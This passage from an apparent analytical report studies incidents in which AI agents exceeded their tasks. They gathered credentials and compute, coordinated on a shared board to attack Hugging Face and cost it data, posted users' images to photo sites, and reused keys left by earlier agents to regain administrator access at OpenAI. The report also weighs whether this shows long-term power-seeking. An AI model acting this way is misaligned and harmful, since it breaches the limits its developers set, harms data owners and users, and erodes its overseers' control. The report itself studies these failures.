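The harm in these cases did not require a coherent long-term goal. Hugging Face would have lost the same data even if every agent's aim had disappeared when its run ended. The aim of passing a test was enough to make credentials, computing resources and cooperation useful, and the agents went well beyond their task to get them. This behavior fits this report's definition of power-seeking, and its scale was much larger than in the laboratory tests. Other harms may require even less of an aim. Engadget reports that OpenAI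 found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing websites.

None of these cases shows a long-term goal either. Better evidence of one would be an agent that kept its access after its task no longer required it, or hid from its developers to protect a purpose that no task had given it. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, one posted on the board that the access no longer worked and another decided to wait. The main coordinators had stopped running a day earlier, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and activity on the board had fallen sharply.

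The attack on Hugging Face shows an aim lasting longer than niplav's description of misbehaviour as opportunistic would suggest. That description fits many of the individual decisions, but they were part of larger projects. The agents wrote these projects down and passed them on, so no single agent had to pursue the aim throughout. The access they gained could also outlast them. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to one of its internal systems.

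The incidents can't rule out longer-lasting aims in other settings. The agents at OpenAI ran for days on tasks that ended when they submitted an answer, so there was little chance to observe an aim that lasted for months.
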